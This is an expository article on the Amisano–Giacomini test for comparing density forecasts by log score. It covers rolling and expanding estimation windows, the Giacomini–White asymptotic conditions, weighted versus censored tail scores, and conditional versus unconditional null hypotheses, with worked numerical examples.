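# The Amisano–Giacomini test for comparing density forecasts, and its use when models are re-estimated over time

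## Density forecasts, log scores and ways of re-estimating a model

The Amisano–Giacomini test compares two methods of producing density forecasts. A density forecast gives a whole probability distribution for a future value, such as next year's inflation rate, while a point forecast gives a single number. The test uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the density that a forecast assigned to the value that occurred. When one method has a higher average log score over a run of forecasts, the test assesses whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce. Amisano and Giacomini (2007) proposed the test in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests* for forecasts from almost any source, including parametric, non-parametric and Bayesian methods.

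Most forecasting models have parameters that forecasters re-estimate as data come in. The test takes its critical values from the normal distribution, and the theory behind them assumes that each forecast uses a window of past data of bounded length. In many applied studies, however, the window grows with every forecast, and the forecasts are for several periods ahead. The test's reliability in those studies depends on which hypothesis the researcher wants to test and how the forecasts were produced.

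Density forecasts are common in central banking. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, studied the "fan charts" of inflation that the Bank of England and Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research had by then published every quarter for ten years. A density forecast gives the probability that a variable such as inflation will fall in any given range, whereas an interval forecast gives it for only one range, say between 1% and 3%. Readers can therefore use density forecasts to look up the risk that concerns them, such as a recession or a missed inflation target. The simplest method, which is the opening example in Corradi and Swanson's *Predictive Density Evaluation* (2005), is to assume that the variable follows a normal distribution with the mean and variance of past data. More elaborate models let the mean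 or variance depend on recent events. Some density forecasts, such as those that professional forecasters supply in surveys, come from no model at all.

### The log score

The log score of a forecast with density p is log p(y), where y is the outcome and log is the natural logarithm throughout. A higher score is better. The score difference d is one forecast's log score minus the other's for the same outcome.

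For example, two forecasts might both be normal with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 2. Their log scores for four possible outcomes are as follows.

| Outcome | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | d (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −1.61 | +0.69 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.74 | +0.32 |
| 2 | −2.92 | −2.11 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −5.42 | −2.74 | −2.68 |

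The wide forecast scores higher when the outcome is 2, because its density there is 2.24 times that of the narrow one (the exponential of 0.81). The narrow forecast scores higher when the outcome is 0, and the two tie at about 1.36 on either side of zero. The narrow forecast's score can exceed the wide one's by at most 0.69, but it can fall short by any amount if the outcome is far enough from zero. A few extreme outcomes can therefore give the wide forecast the higher average score even if the narrow one scores higher in most periods.

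The log score depends only on the density at the value that occurred. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, illustrates why one might want this with an imaginary football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster had given Brazil a 55% chance and another 50%. The log score ranks the 55% forecast higher, but the Brier score, a rival rule built on squared errors, favours the 50% forecast because of how the two forecasters had divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome probability zero gets a log score of minus infinity, and MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result. If a gambler bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, the gambler's log score minus the bookmaker's equals the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's wealth has changed.

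The log score of a density forecast can be positive because a density can exceed 1, whereas log scores for discrete outcomes, such as football results, are never above zero. The score also depends on the units, so measuring inflation in basis points instead of percentage points lowers every score by the same constant. The comparison uses differences because this constant drops out of d.

A further property makes the log score suitable for comparing forecasters. It is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster who believes in some distribution gets the best expected score, by that same belief, only by reporting it. Many other scores are strictly proper too, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. A verdict from the Amisano–Giacomini test is thus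 a verdict by the log score. (Like much of the recent literature, Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus sign in front of the score, so that lower is better. Readers should check the sign before comparing results across papers.)

### Closeness to an unknown truth

Suppose the outcome really comes from a density f. The Kullback–Leibler distance of a forecast g from f is the expected shortfall of g's log score below the score that f itself would have had:

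$$KL(f, g) = E[\log f(Y) - \log g(Y)]$$

The expectation is over outcomes Y drawn from f. The distance is zero when g equals f and positive otherwise. Nobody knows f, so nobody can compute the distance for either forecast alone. Subtracting one distance from the other, however, removes the unknown term:

$$KL(f, g_2) - KL(f, g_1) = E[\log g_1(Y) - \log g_2(Y)] = E[d]$$

The expected score difference is positive exactly when the first forecast is closer to the true density. The term that depends only on the true density cancels in this difference, so the average of d over past forecasts estimates the expected difference from observable quantities. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) used this cancellation in *Comparing Density Forecast Models* to compare models for stock returns. It allows researchers to determine which model is closer to the truth even when all of them are wrong.

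In the example of the two normals, if outcomes truly have standard deviation 1, the expected score difference is 0.32 in favour of the narrow forecast. If they have standard deviation 2, it is 0.81 in favour of the wide one. These numbers are the Kullback–Leibler distances between the two densities in each direction. Because they differ, the measure is not a distance in the geometric sense, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. If the true standard deviation is about 1.36, both forecasts are equally far from the truth by this measure and the expected score difference is zero, so two forecasts can have equal expected scores even when both are wrong and they differ from each other.

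### Fixed, rolling and expanding samples

Comparing two models' likelihoods on the same data used to fit them favors the more flexible model, because extra parameters can fit noise. An out-of-sample exercise instead imitates real forecasting. At each date, called the forecast origin, the researcher uses only the data available by then to forecast a value h periods ahead, where h is the horizon, and scores the forecast once the outcome is known.

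Let the first origin be period R and let there be P forecasts in all. In the notation of West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, the first forecast is then for period R + h and the last, made at R + P − 1, is for period R + P − 1 + h. Three ways of choosing the estimation data are standard. Under the fixed scheme the researcher estimates the parameters once, on the first R observations, and never updates them. Under the rolling scheme the researcher re-estimates at every origin on the latest R observations. Under the expanding scheme the researcher re-estimates at every origin on all observations so far. With R = 5, P = 4 and h = 2, the timeline runs like this:

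| Origin | Fixed: data used | Rolling: data used | Expanding: data used | Period forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 7 |
| 6 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 1–6 | 8 |
| 7 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 1–7 | 9 |
| 8 | 1–5 | 4–8 | 1–8 | 10 |

Under the fixed scheme, the coefficients do not change, but the forecasts still use later data. For example, a model that predicts inflation from its latest value uses the newest value available at each forecast origin.

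Bao and colleagues used rolling samples because old data may be misleading if the economy has changed, though they granted that the expanding scheme uses more observations. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, explain that a larger R gives better parameter estimates but leaves fewer forecasts from which to judge accuracy.

The schemes also differ in how estimation error changes over time. Suppose the data are independent draws from a normal distribution with known variance 1, and a forecaster estimates the mean by averaging n observations. Error in the estimated mean then lowers the expected log score by 1/(2n). With a rolling window of 50 observations, this loss is 0.01 at every forecast origin. With an expanding sample that starts at 50 observations, the loss also starts at 0.01, but it falls to 0.0025 at 200 observations and keeps falling as the sample grows.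 Under the fixed scheme, the estimation error from the first 50 observations stays in every forecast.

In the general case, Bao and colleagues split the Kullback–Leibler distance of an estimated forecast from the truth into the distance that would remain at the model's best parameter values and the effect of the estimates differing from those values. The best values maximise the expected log score, and they exist even when the model is wrong. Under standard conditions, maximum-likelihood estimates converge to them as the estimation sample grows.

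Most econometricians, including West and McCracken, and Clark and McCracken, use "recursive" only for the expanding scheme. But Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, describes researchers who "recursively estimate" their models and then adds that the estimation period could be fixed or rolling instead of expanding. If a study describes its forecasts only as recursive, the reader has to find out which observations went into each estimate.

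### Three meanings of "overlap"

Econometricians speak of overlap in three unrelated senses, and a single study can involve all of them.

Under the rolling scheme, estimation samples at neighbouring origins share R − 1 of their R observations, while samples whose origins are R or more periods apart share none. Under the expanding scheme, any two estimation samples share at least the first R observations, no matter how far apart their origins are.

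Forecast horizons overlap when h is greater than 1. In the timeline above, the forecast made in period 5 covers periods 6 and 7, and the one made in period 6 covers periods 7 and 8, so a surprise in period 7 affects both outcomes. Mitchell and Hall note that one should therefore expect serial dependence in multi-period forecasts even when the densities are correct. For an ideal point forecast, each error is correlated only with errors fewer than h periods away. This dependence would remain even if the forecaster knew every parameter and had nothing to estimate.

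Two models overlap when they may coincide at their limiting parameter values, even if neither contains the other. For example, one model might predict inflation from past inflation and unemployment, and another from past inflation and oil prices. If neither unemployment nor oil prices help to predict inflation, both models reduce to the same forecast from past inflation. Nested models are the special case in which one model is a restricted version of the other, as when one uses only past inflation and the other adds unemployment.

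### The vocabulary of testing

The null hypothesis is the claim under test, here that the two methods have equal expected log scores. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A researcher who rejects whenever the p-value is below 0.05 intends to reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. The test's size is how often it actually rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one.

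To obtain a p-value one needs to know how much the average of d would vary from sample to sample. If the score differences were uncorrelated over time, their ordinary variance divided by P would give the variance of the average. With correlated data the long-run variance takes its place. It equals the variance plus twice the sum of all autocovariances, an autocovariance being the covariance of d with its own value some number of periods earlier:

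$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \gamma_3 + \dots)$$

If neighbouring score differences have a correlation of 0.5 and those further apart have none, the long-run variance is twice the ordinary variance. A researcher who used the ordinary variance in a test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time in large samples.

### Two ancestors

The test builds on two earlier ones. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood ratio tests for model selection and non-nested hypotheses*, compared the likelihoods of two models fitted to the same data. Either or both models could be wrong, and the null hypothesis was that they are equally close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler distance. Vuong gave separate procedures for non-nested, overlapping and nested models because the likelihood ratio behaves differently in each case. Giacomini (2002), in an earlier paper also titled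 *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, presented the unweighted form of the test as an extension of Vuong's to time series and out-of-sample forecasts.

The Amisano–Giacomini test also builds on the test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 for comparing forecast losses, such as squared errors. Diebold describes its purpose as determining whether the winner of a forecasting contest is "truly superior or merely lucky". The test averages the differences between two forecasters' losses in each period and divides by a standard error that allows for serial correlation. It assumes only that the mean, variance and autocovariances of these differences do not change over time, so the forecasts may come from surveys, financial markets or a proprietary model that the researcher never sees. The same calculation compares density forecasts when the loss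 is the negative of the log score. Vuong's null hypothesis is about models at their best parameter values, whereas Diebold and Mariano's is about the forecasts actually made, including their estimation error.

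## How the Amisano–Giacomini test works

### The calculation

To carry out the test, a researcher needs two series of density forecasts and the outcomes. Let f and g be the densities that the two methods issued at origin s for period s + h. The score difference for that period is

$$d_{s+h} = \log f_s(y_{s+h}) - \log g_s(y_{s+h})$$

The null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero at every origin. The researcher averages the P differences:

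$$\bar d = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{s=R}^{R+P-1} d_{s+h}$$

The next step is to estimate the long-run variance. Bonaccolto and Caporin (2014), in *Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles*, applied the test to forecasts of the volatility of US stocks, and they used a common estimator that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(1-\frac{j}{q+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j$$

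Here the j-th γ is the sample autocovariance of score differences j periods apart, and the researcher chooses the number of lags, q. The weights shrink as the lag grows, which keeps the estimate from turning negative. With q = 0 the formula gives the ordinary variance. The test statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt{P}}$$

If the null hypothesis is true and P is large, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A researcher testing at the 5% level therefore rejects the null when t is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A positive value favours the first method and a negative value the second.

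Suppose a researcher has 100 one-step forecasts from each method, and the score differences have a mean of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.25 and no serial correlation. The standard error is 0.25/√100 = 0.025, so t = 0.05/0.025 = 2.0. A standard normal variable lies at least that far from zero with probability 0.046, which is the p-value. The researcher rejects the null at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

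The mean of 0.05 implies that the first method's density at the outcome was, on geometric average over the 100 periods, about 5% higher than the second method's. A 95% confidence interval for the expected difference runs from about 0.001 to 0.099, so the data are compatible with an advantage anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The same mean and standard deviation from only 25 forecasts would give t = 1.0 and a p-value of 0.32. With 100 forecasts, if neighbouring differences had a correlation of 0.3 and those further apart were uncorrelated, t would be 1.58 and the p-value 0.11.

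The test is poor at detecting a reversal in which method is better, because its statistic depends on the average score difference. If the first method is better by 0.2 per forecast in the first half of the sample and worse by 0.2 in the second half, the null is false at every origin, yet the average difference has an expected value of zero. A plot of the score differences over time would show the reversal.

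### Why the statistic is approximately normal

The normal critical values come from a limit theorem in which the number of forecasts, P, grows to infinity. In most earlier theory of forecast comparison, the estimation sample also grows, so estimation error eventually vanishes. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, instead let P grow while the estimation window stays bounded. Parameter estimates then never settle at their limiting values, so the limit theory retains the estimators' finite-sample properties. The Amisano–Giacomini test uses this framework.

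The working-paper version, by Giacomini and White (2003), requires a bounded estimation window, data whose dependence dies out over time, finite moments of the loss differences (here, score differences), and a variance that stays above zero.

A forecast made at origin s with a window of R observations uses data from periods s − R + 1 to s, and its score also depends on the outcome in period s + h. Because the window is bounded, each score difference depends on at most R + h consecutive periods of data, however long the full sample is.

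The second condition concerns the data themselves. Statisticians call a series mixing if events far apart in time are nearly independent. One measure of this takes any event A that depends on data up to some date, and any event B that depends on data from k periods later onwards, and finds the largest possible gap between the probability that both occur and the product of their separate probabilities:

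$$\alpha(k) = \sup_{A,B}\,|\Pr(A \cap B) - \Pr(A)\Pr(B)|$$

If the past and the future were independent, α(k) would be zero. In a mixing series it falls to zero as k grows.

Together, the first two conditions make the score differences mixing. Halbert White and Ian Domowitz showed in 1984 that a function of finitely many neighbouring values of a mixing series is itself mixing, at the same rate. For example, with R = 50 and h = 1, each score difference uses a block of 51 periods. If two score differences are 151 periods apart, the last observation in the earlier block and the first in the later block are 101 periods apart, so the two score differences can be no more dependent than data separated by 101 periods. As the score differences move further apart, so do the blocks, and the dependence dies out.

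This argument breaks down with an expanding sample, because every block starts in period 1 and the number of observations behind each difference grows without limit. Giacomini and White therefore exclude the expanding scheme from their theorem. The statistic could still be normal under that scheme, but showing this would require a different proof. Under the fixed scheme, all the score differences depend on the same first R observations, and McCracken (2019), in a simulation study also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, gives an example in which normality fails.

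Researchers can vary the length of a bounded window from one forecast origin to the next, for instance to discard data from before a break in the economy, as long as it never exceeds a fixed maximum. They can also give older observations in the window less weight. But the normal approximation can still be poor when the window is bounded. With R = 200 and P = 80, any two rolling windows share at least 121 observations, so no two score differences are based on separate estimation data. The theorem describes the limit as P becomes large relative to R, and 80 forecasts are far from that limit.

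The mixing condition excludes series with a unit root, such as a random walk, in which the effect of a shock never fades. But it allows the distribution of the data to change over time. Giacomini and White consider such changes normal in economics, where laws and technology change and statistical agencies revise their definitions.

The third condition, finite moments, prevents a few extreme score differences from dominating the average. It can fail even for ordinary-looking forecasts. For the narrow and wide normal forecasts compared earlier, the score difference is

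$$d = \log 2 - \tfrac{3}{8}y^2$$

The score difference d depends on the square of the outcome, so its variance depends on the outcome's fourth moment. A Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom has heavier tails than the normal, with a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment. If outcomes follow this distribution, d has an infinite variance and the theorem does not apply. Financial returns often have tails heavy enough to make this a practical concern.

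Giacomini and White's theorem for multi-step forecasts trades the second condition off against the third. It requires the differences to have slightly more than r finite moments for some r above 2, and α(k) to fall faster than k to the power −r/(r − 2). That means faster than 1/k² when r = 4, and faster than 1/k⁵ when r = 2.5, which permits heavier tails.

The fourth condition rules out division by zero. If the two methods always issued the same density, every score difference would be zero and so would the standard error. Nested models come close to this when the smaller model is correct. Suppose outcomes are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The smaller model fixes the mean at its true value of zero, and the larger one estimates it by the average of the last R observations. The score difference, smaller model minus larger, is

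$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar y^2 - y\,\bar y$$

where ȳ is the estimated mean. Its variance is 1/R + 1/(2R²), which is about 0.02 for R = 50 and 0.002 for R = 500. If R grew without limit, the two forecasts would become identical and the variance would go to zero. With a bounded window the estimated mean keeps fluctuating, so the variance stays positive and the theorem covers nested models as well.

The proof first applies a central limit theorem for mixing data to show that the average difference, multiplied by √P and divided by its true long-run standard deviation, is approximately standard normal. It then applies a law of large numbers to the sample autocovariances to show that the estimated long-run variance converges to the true one and can replace it.

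The theorems in the 2003 paper concern a stricter null hypothesis than Amisano and Giacomini's: that the expected score difference is zero given everything known at the forecast origin. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, dispute that this stricter null can ever hold with rolling windows. According to McCracken, the 2006 article also has a theorem for the unconditional null, which the Amisano–Giacomini test uses. The choice of null affects the variance estimate. Under the stricter null, nobody can predict the next score difference, so one-step differences are uncorrelated and their ordinary variance is enough. The unconditional null allows even one-step differences to be correlated.

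### From non-nested models to forecasting methods

Giacomini's 2002 paper covered density forecasts from non-nested parametric models, with known or estimated parameters. One version of its test used normal critical values, and another used the bootstrap, which approximates a statistic's distribution by resampling the data. Giacomini examined the size and power of the unweighted test in simulations, then compared GARCH forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. In GARCH models, the variance of returns depends on recent shocks, and the models she compared assumed different distributions for those shocks.

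The 2007 article extended the test to nested models and to forecasts from Bayesian, semi-parametric and non-parametric methods. The bounded window makes both extensions possible because it keeps the variance positive for nested models, as in the example of the estimated mean, and removes the need to derive how each estimator behaves in large samples. The proof treats an estimator simply as a rule that turns the latest R observations into a density. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, follow Amisano and Giacomini in calling the object of comparison a forecast method, meaning all of the forecaster's choices together, including the predictors, any econometric model and the way of estimating it.

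Amisano and Giacomini applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from Phillips curves, which relate inflation to slack in the economy, such as unemployment. They compared linear Phillips curves, whose coefficients are constant, with Markov-switching ones, whose coefficients change when the economy moves between unobserved regimes. The chance of moving depends only on the current regime. They estimated the models by maximum likelihood, which picks the single set of parameter values that best fits the data, and by Bayesian methods, which average forecasts over many parameter values in proportion to their plausibility. On data for 1958–2004, they found that the Markov-switching model estimated by maximum likelihood gave the best density forecasts.

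This application included a comparison of forecasts from maximum-likelihood and Bayesian estimates of the same model. The two sets of estimates normally converge to the same values as the sample grows. At those limiting values the forecasts are identical and their expected score difference is zero, so a test of models at their limiting parameters could not compare them. Any difference between the forecasts in Amisano and Giacomini's results must come from how the two estimation methods deal with limited data. Their conclusion therefore applies to a model together with an estimation method, and does not establish that the Markov-switching Phillips curve is the better description of the economy.

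Choosing the best of several methods also involves more than one test. Two models, each estimated in two ways, give four forecasting methods and six pairs to compare. If the six tests were independent and every null hypothesis were true, the chance of at least one rejection at the 5% level would be 26%. The tests are not independent, because they share forecasts, but the risk of a false rejection still grows with the number of pairs. Diks and colleagues point to an extension by Bao and colleagues that replaces the separate tests with a single test of the null hypothesis that no method is more accurate than a chosen benchmark.

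### Weighting the tails or the centre

Some users care about only part of the distribution. A risk manager at a bank wants accurate probabilities of large losses and may not mind how a forecast divides the remaining probability among ordinary days. Amisano and Giacomini therefore let the researcher multiply each score difference by a weight that depends on the outcome:

$$d^{w}_{s+h} = w(y_{s+h})\,[\log f_s(y_{s+h}) - \log g_s(y_{s+h})]$$

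The rest of the calculation stays the same. Bonaccolto and Caporin tried five weights. They standardised each outcome by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and built the weights from the standard normal density φ and cumulative distribution Φ. The table shows the weight each formula gives to three standardised outcomes.

| Focus | Formula | Outcome −2 | Outcome 0 | Outcome 2 |
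|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | φ(y) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Both tails | 1 − φ(y)/φ(0) | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Right tail | Φ(y) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Left tail | 1 − Φ(y) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bonaccolto and Caporin standardised with the mean and standard deviation of the same window that they used to estimate the forecasts, so each weighted difference still depends on a bounded stretch of data. If they had used the mean of all data to date, the weights would have depended on an expanding sample.

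A simpler choice gives weight 1 to outcomes below a threshold and weight 0 to all others. Diks and colleagues suggest using a threshold from policy, such as an inflation target, or otherwise a quantile of the data.

With weights of this kind, the weighted log score can favour a wrong density over the true one. Diks and colleagues show this by comparing a standard normal forecast with a Student-t forecast that has five degrees of freedom and is scaled to the same variance. The Student-t density is higher than the normal density everywhere below about −2.5. If the threshold lies below that point, the Student-t forecast scores higher on every outcome in the tail, and all other outcomes get zero weight. The normal forecast can therefore never have the higher weighted score, even if the data are normal.

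The flaw arises because the weights remove most of the penalty for exaggerating the probability of the tail. A density must integrate to 1, so a forecaster who puts more probability in the tail must put less elsewhere. The ordinary log score penalises this whenever an outcome falls where the density is now too low, but the weighted score gives little or no weight to most of those outcomes.

Smooth weights have the same problem. A forecaster who believes that the outcome has density p maximises the expected weighted score by reporting a density proportional to w(y)p(y) instead of p(y). Under the centre weight in the table, someone who believes in a standard normal distribution does best by reporting a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.71. The weighted log score is therefore proper only when the weight is constant. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan made the same objection in 2011.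 Corradi and Swanson had earlier warned that the Kullback–Leibler distance gives no straightforward measure of accuracy over one region.

The weighted test can therefore produce a small p-value in favour of the worse forecast. Even if t is calculated correctly and the expected weighted difference really is nonzero, the sign of that difference no longer shows which forecast is closer to the truth.

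Diks and colleagues proposed two replacements. Let A be the region of interest. Their conditional likelihood score uses the density of the outcome given that it falls in A, and ignores outcomes elsewhere:

$$S^{cond}(f; y) = 1\{y \in A\}\,\log\frac{f(y)}{\int_A f(u)\,du}$$

The term 1{y ∈ A} equals 1 if the outcome is in A and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total probability the forecast gave to A keeps a forecast from scoring higher just because it put more probability there. The score therefore measures how well the forecast captures the shape of the density within A, but not whether the total probability it gave to A is right.

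Their censored likelihood score keeps the ordinary log score inside A. When the outcome falls outside A, it uses the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast gave to the outside:

$$S^{cens}(f; y) = 1\{y \in A\}\log f(y) + 1\{y \notin A\}\log\left(1-\int_A f(u)\,du\right)$$

A forecaster who overstates the probability of the tail now receives a small penalty each time the outcome falls outside it. The score does not depend on where outside A the outcome falls.

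The normal and Student-t forecasts show how the scores differ. Let A be the region below −3. The normal forecast gives this region a probability of 0.00135, and the Student-t forecast gives it 0.00586. The next table shows the normal forecast's score minus the Student-t forecast's score, and the expected difference if the data are standard normal.

| Score | Outcome −3.5 | Any outcome above −3 | Expected difference |
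|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score | −1.45 | 0 | −0.0014 |
| Conditional likelihood | +0.02 | 0 | +0.0005 |
| Censored likelihood | −1.45 | +0.0045 | +0.0031 |

The weighted log score has a negative expected difference, so it favours the wrong forecast, while both replacements favour the correct one. For an outcome of −3.5, the censored score favours the Student-t forecast as strongly as the weighted score does, but the small gains from all the other outcomes outweigh this. In simulations, Diks and colleagues found that the censored score performed better than the conditional one in every case they considered, which they attribute to the censored score using more of the relevant information. The final version of their work is *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (2011).

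Gneiting and Ranjan's alternative was a weighted form of the continuous ranked probability score. For each possible threshold, this score compares the forecast probability of an outcome below the threshold with what happened, coded as 1 if the outcome was below and 0 if not. It then adds up the squared errors over all thresholds. Gneiting and Ranjan weight the thresholds instead of the outcomes, so a forecaster minimises the expected penalty at every threshold by reporting honest probabilities, whatever the weights. However, this score no longer measures Kullback–Leibler distance, and a researcher who uses it tests a different null hypothesis from equal expected log scores.

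Researchers can replace d with the difference in any of these scores and compute the t-statistic as before, under the same kinds of conditions. But extreme tails contain few outcomes, so they provide little evidence. If the data are standard normal, a sample of 100 independent outcomes has none below −3 about 87% of the time. In such a sample, with the two unchanging forecasts in the example, every weighted or conditional difference is zero, and every censored difference is the same small positive number. The estimated variance is then zero, so the test statistic is undefined.

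## The case for testing forecasts as they were made

Forecasters have to use estimated parameters, because nobody knows the values to which the estimates would converge in an infinite sample. The accuracy of next quarter's forecast therefore depends on the model, how the forecaster estimates it, and which data they use. For this reason, Giacomini and White compare whole forecasting methods, including the estimation window, and the Amisano–Giacomini test does the same for density forecasts.

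Much of the earlier theory, following Kenneth West's 1996 work, instead compares models at their limiting parameter values. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, still divide tests of equal accuracy into these two kinds. The two kinds of test can disagree because a true model with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a simple false one.

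### A true model that forecasts worse

Suppose outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and two forecasters know the variance. One always issues a normal density centred on zero. The other centres the density on ȳ, the average of the latest R outcomes. The averaging forecaster has a correct model, since it allows for any mean. The zero forecaster's model is false unless m is zero.

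A normal density with centre c and variance s² earns the log score

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) - \frac{(y-c)^2}{2s^2}$$

The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the score difference, averaging forecast minus zero forecast, is

$$d = \frac{y^2 - (y-\bar y)^2}{2s^2}$$

The expected value of y² is s² + m². The error y − ȳ has mean zero, and its variance is s² from the new outcome plus s²/R from the estimated mean. The two parts add up because the new outcome is independent of the window. Subtracting, s² drops out:

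$$E[d] = \frac{m^2 - s^2/R}{2s^2}$$

Bias adds m² to the expected squared error of the zero forecast, while estimation variance adds s²/R to that of the averaging forecast. The expected scores are therefore equal only if m² = s²/R. With R = 25 and s = 1, this means m = ±0.2. If m is 0.1, the expected difference is −0.015, and the zero forecast is better even though its model is false.

The null hypothesis therefore depends on the window. The next table keeps m = 0.2 and s = 1 and changes only R.

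| Observations in the window | Expected score difference | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.030 | Zero |
| 25 | 0 | Neither |
| 50 | +0.010 | Averaging |
| 100 | +0.015 | Averaging |
| Limit as the window grows | +0.020 | Averaging |

A comparison at limiting parameters uses only the last row, where the averaging model wins for every m other than zero. A forecaster with ten usable observations who relied on that comparison would pick the worse method. If m is exactly zero, the two models coincide in the limit and are rated equally good, although the averaging forecast still loses 1/(2R) every period. Larger models lose more. In a correctly specified regression with normal errors, each coefficient adds roughly 1/(2R) to the loss, so estimating twenty coefficients from 100 observations adds about 0.1 per forecast.

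Giacomini and White faced this problem when they forecast eight US macroeconomic series from a data set of 146 monthly variables. They compared three ways of handling so many predictors: a sequence of tests that discards variables, a few indexes that summarise them, and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards values set in advance. Shrinkage appeared to do best for measures of real activity. The sequential tests did poorly for most series and horizons, and often forecast less accurately than a random walk or a simple autoregression. For price indexes, none of the three methods was distinguishable from an autoregression. All three used the same data, so the comparison largely measured how well each handled estimation error.

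Their null also gives a reason to evaluate forecasts out of sample. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian had argued that a researcher who wants to learn about limiting parameters in a stable economy should test on the full sample, because using all the data gives the test more power. Giacomini and White accept this argument and use it against the older framework. Holding data back makes more sense when the goal is to learn how well a method forecasts from limited data.

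### Who chose the window?

Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, take the opposite view of the window size R, calling it a nuisance parameter, which affects the result but is of no interest to the researcher. Studies of monthly exchange rates had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 observations, usually reporting results for only one. A researcher might try many windows and report the most favourable result, or happen to choose a window with which the test fails to detect real predictive ability. Rossi and Inoue propose computing the statistic over a range of windows and taking the largest value or the average, with critical values that allow for the search.

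In the zero-versus-average example, windows of 10, 25 and 100 observations give three different answers, and each is correct for its own method. An average of the three statistics would not describe any forecast that someone might issue. Giacomini and White's position is therefore strongest when a forecaster actually uses the window, such as a central bank that re-estimates its model on the latest ten years of data. It is weaker when an academic picks a window to test an economic theory, because a rejection then supports the theory only in combination with that window, and the reader may care about the theory alone.

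Testing forecasts as they were made has a practical advantage when forecasters keep their methods secret, because a researcher can compute the Amisano–Giacomini statistic from the forecasts and outcomes alone. Demetrescu and colleagues note that corrections for estimation error require the model, the estimator and the length of the estimation sample, which most providers do not disclose. (They propose a test of models that does not need these details.) But if the method is secret, the researcher cannot check that it used a bounded window, which the theory behind the critical values requires.

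### Equal on average, or equal at every date

So far the null hypothesis has been unconditional: the expected score difference is zero, averaging over all the windows of data that might have arisen. With F_t standing for everything known at origin t, Giacomini and White's stricter, conditional null is

$$E[d_{t+h} \mid F_t] = 0 \quad \text{at every origin}$$

Under the null hypothesis of equal conditional predictive ability, nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will earn the higher score. Giacomini and White describe predicting the better forecast as the problem a forecaster faces in real time, and as a generalisation of asking which forecast was better on average. For example, one method might score higher in recessions and the other in expansions, with no difference overall.

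To test the conditional null, a researcher picks variables known at the forecast origin, such as the latest score difference or a business-cycle indicator, and checks whether they are correlated with the next score difference. If they are, the researcher can regress past score differences on those variables to forecast the next one, then use the method with the better predicted score. The test has no power against predictability that comes from variables the researcher leaves out.

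The example shows how far apart the two nulls are. Once the window is known, ȳ is a fixed number and only the new outcome is random, so

$$E[d \mid F_t] = \frac{\bar y\,(2m - \bar y)}{2s^2}$$

This is positive when ȳ lies between 0 and 2m. With R = 25, s = 1 and m = 0.2, the unconditional null is true. But ȳ varies around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it falls between 0 and 0.4 in about 68% of windows. The averaging forecast has the higher expected score in those windows. The zero forecast has the higher expected score in the other 32%, by margins large enough to make the two forecasts equal on average over all windows. Someone with a long record of past outcomes could estimate m closely and predict which forecast will have the higher expected score in a given window, even though the averaging forecast uses only 25 observations and the zero forecast uses none.

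### The midpoint condition

Zhu and Timmermann argue that this failure is general. They work with squared errors, but the algebra is the same for two normal densities with a common variance. If the densities have centres a and b, the score difference factors:

$$d = \frac{(a-b)(2y-a-b)}{2s^2}$$

Both centres are known at the origin. Unless they are equal, the conditional expectation of d is zero only if

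$$E[y_{t+1} \mid F_t] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The true conditional mean must be exactly halfway between the two forecasts at every date. Since at least one forecast contains estimation error, the true mean would have to change with that error. In the example, the midpoint is ȳ/2, which changes with each new observation, while the true mean stays at m.

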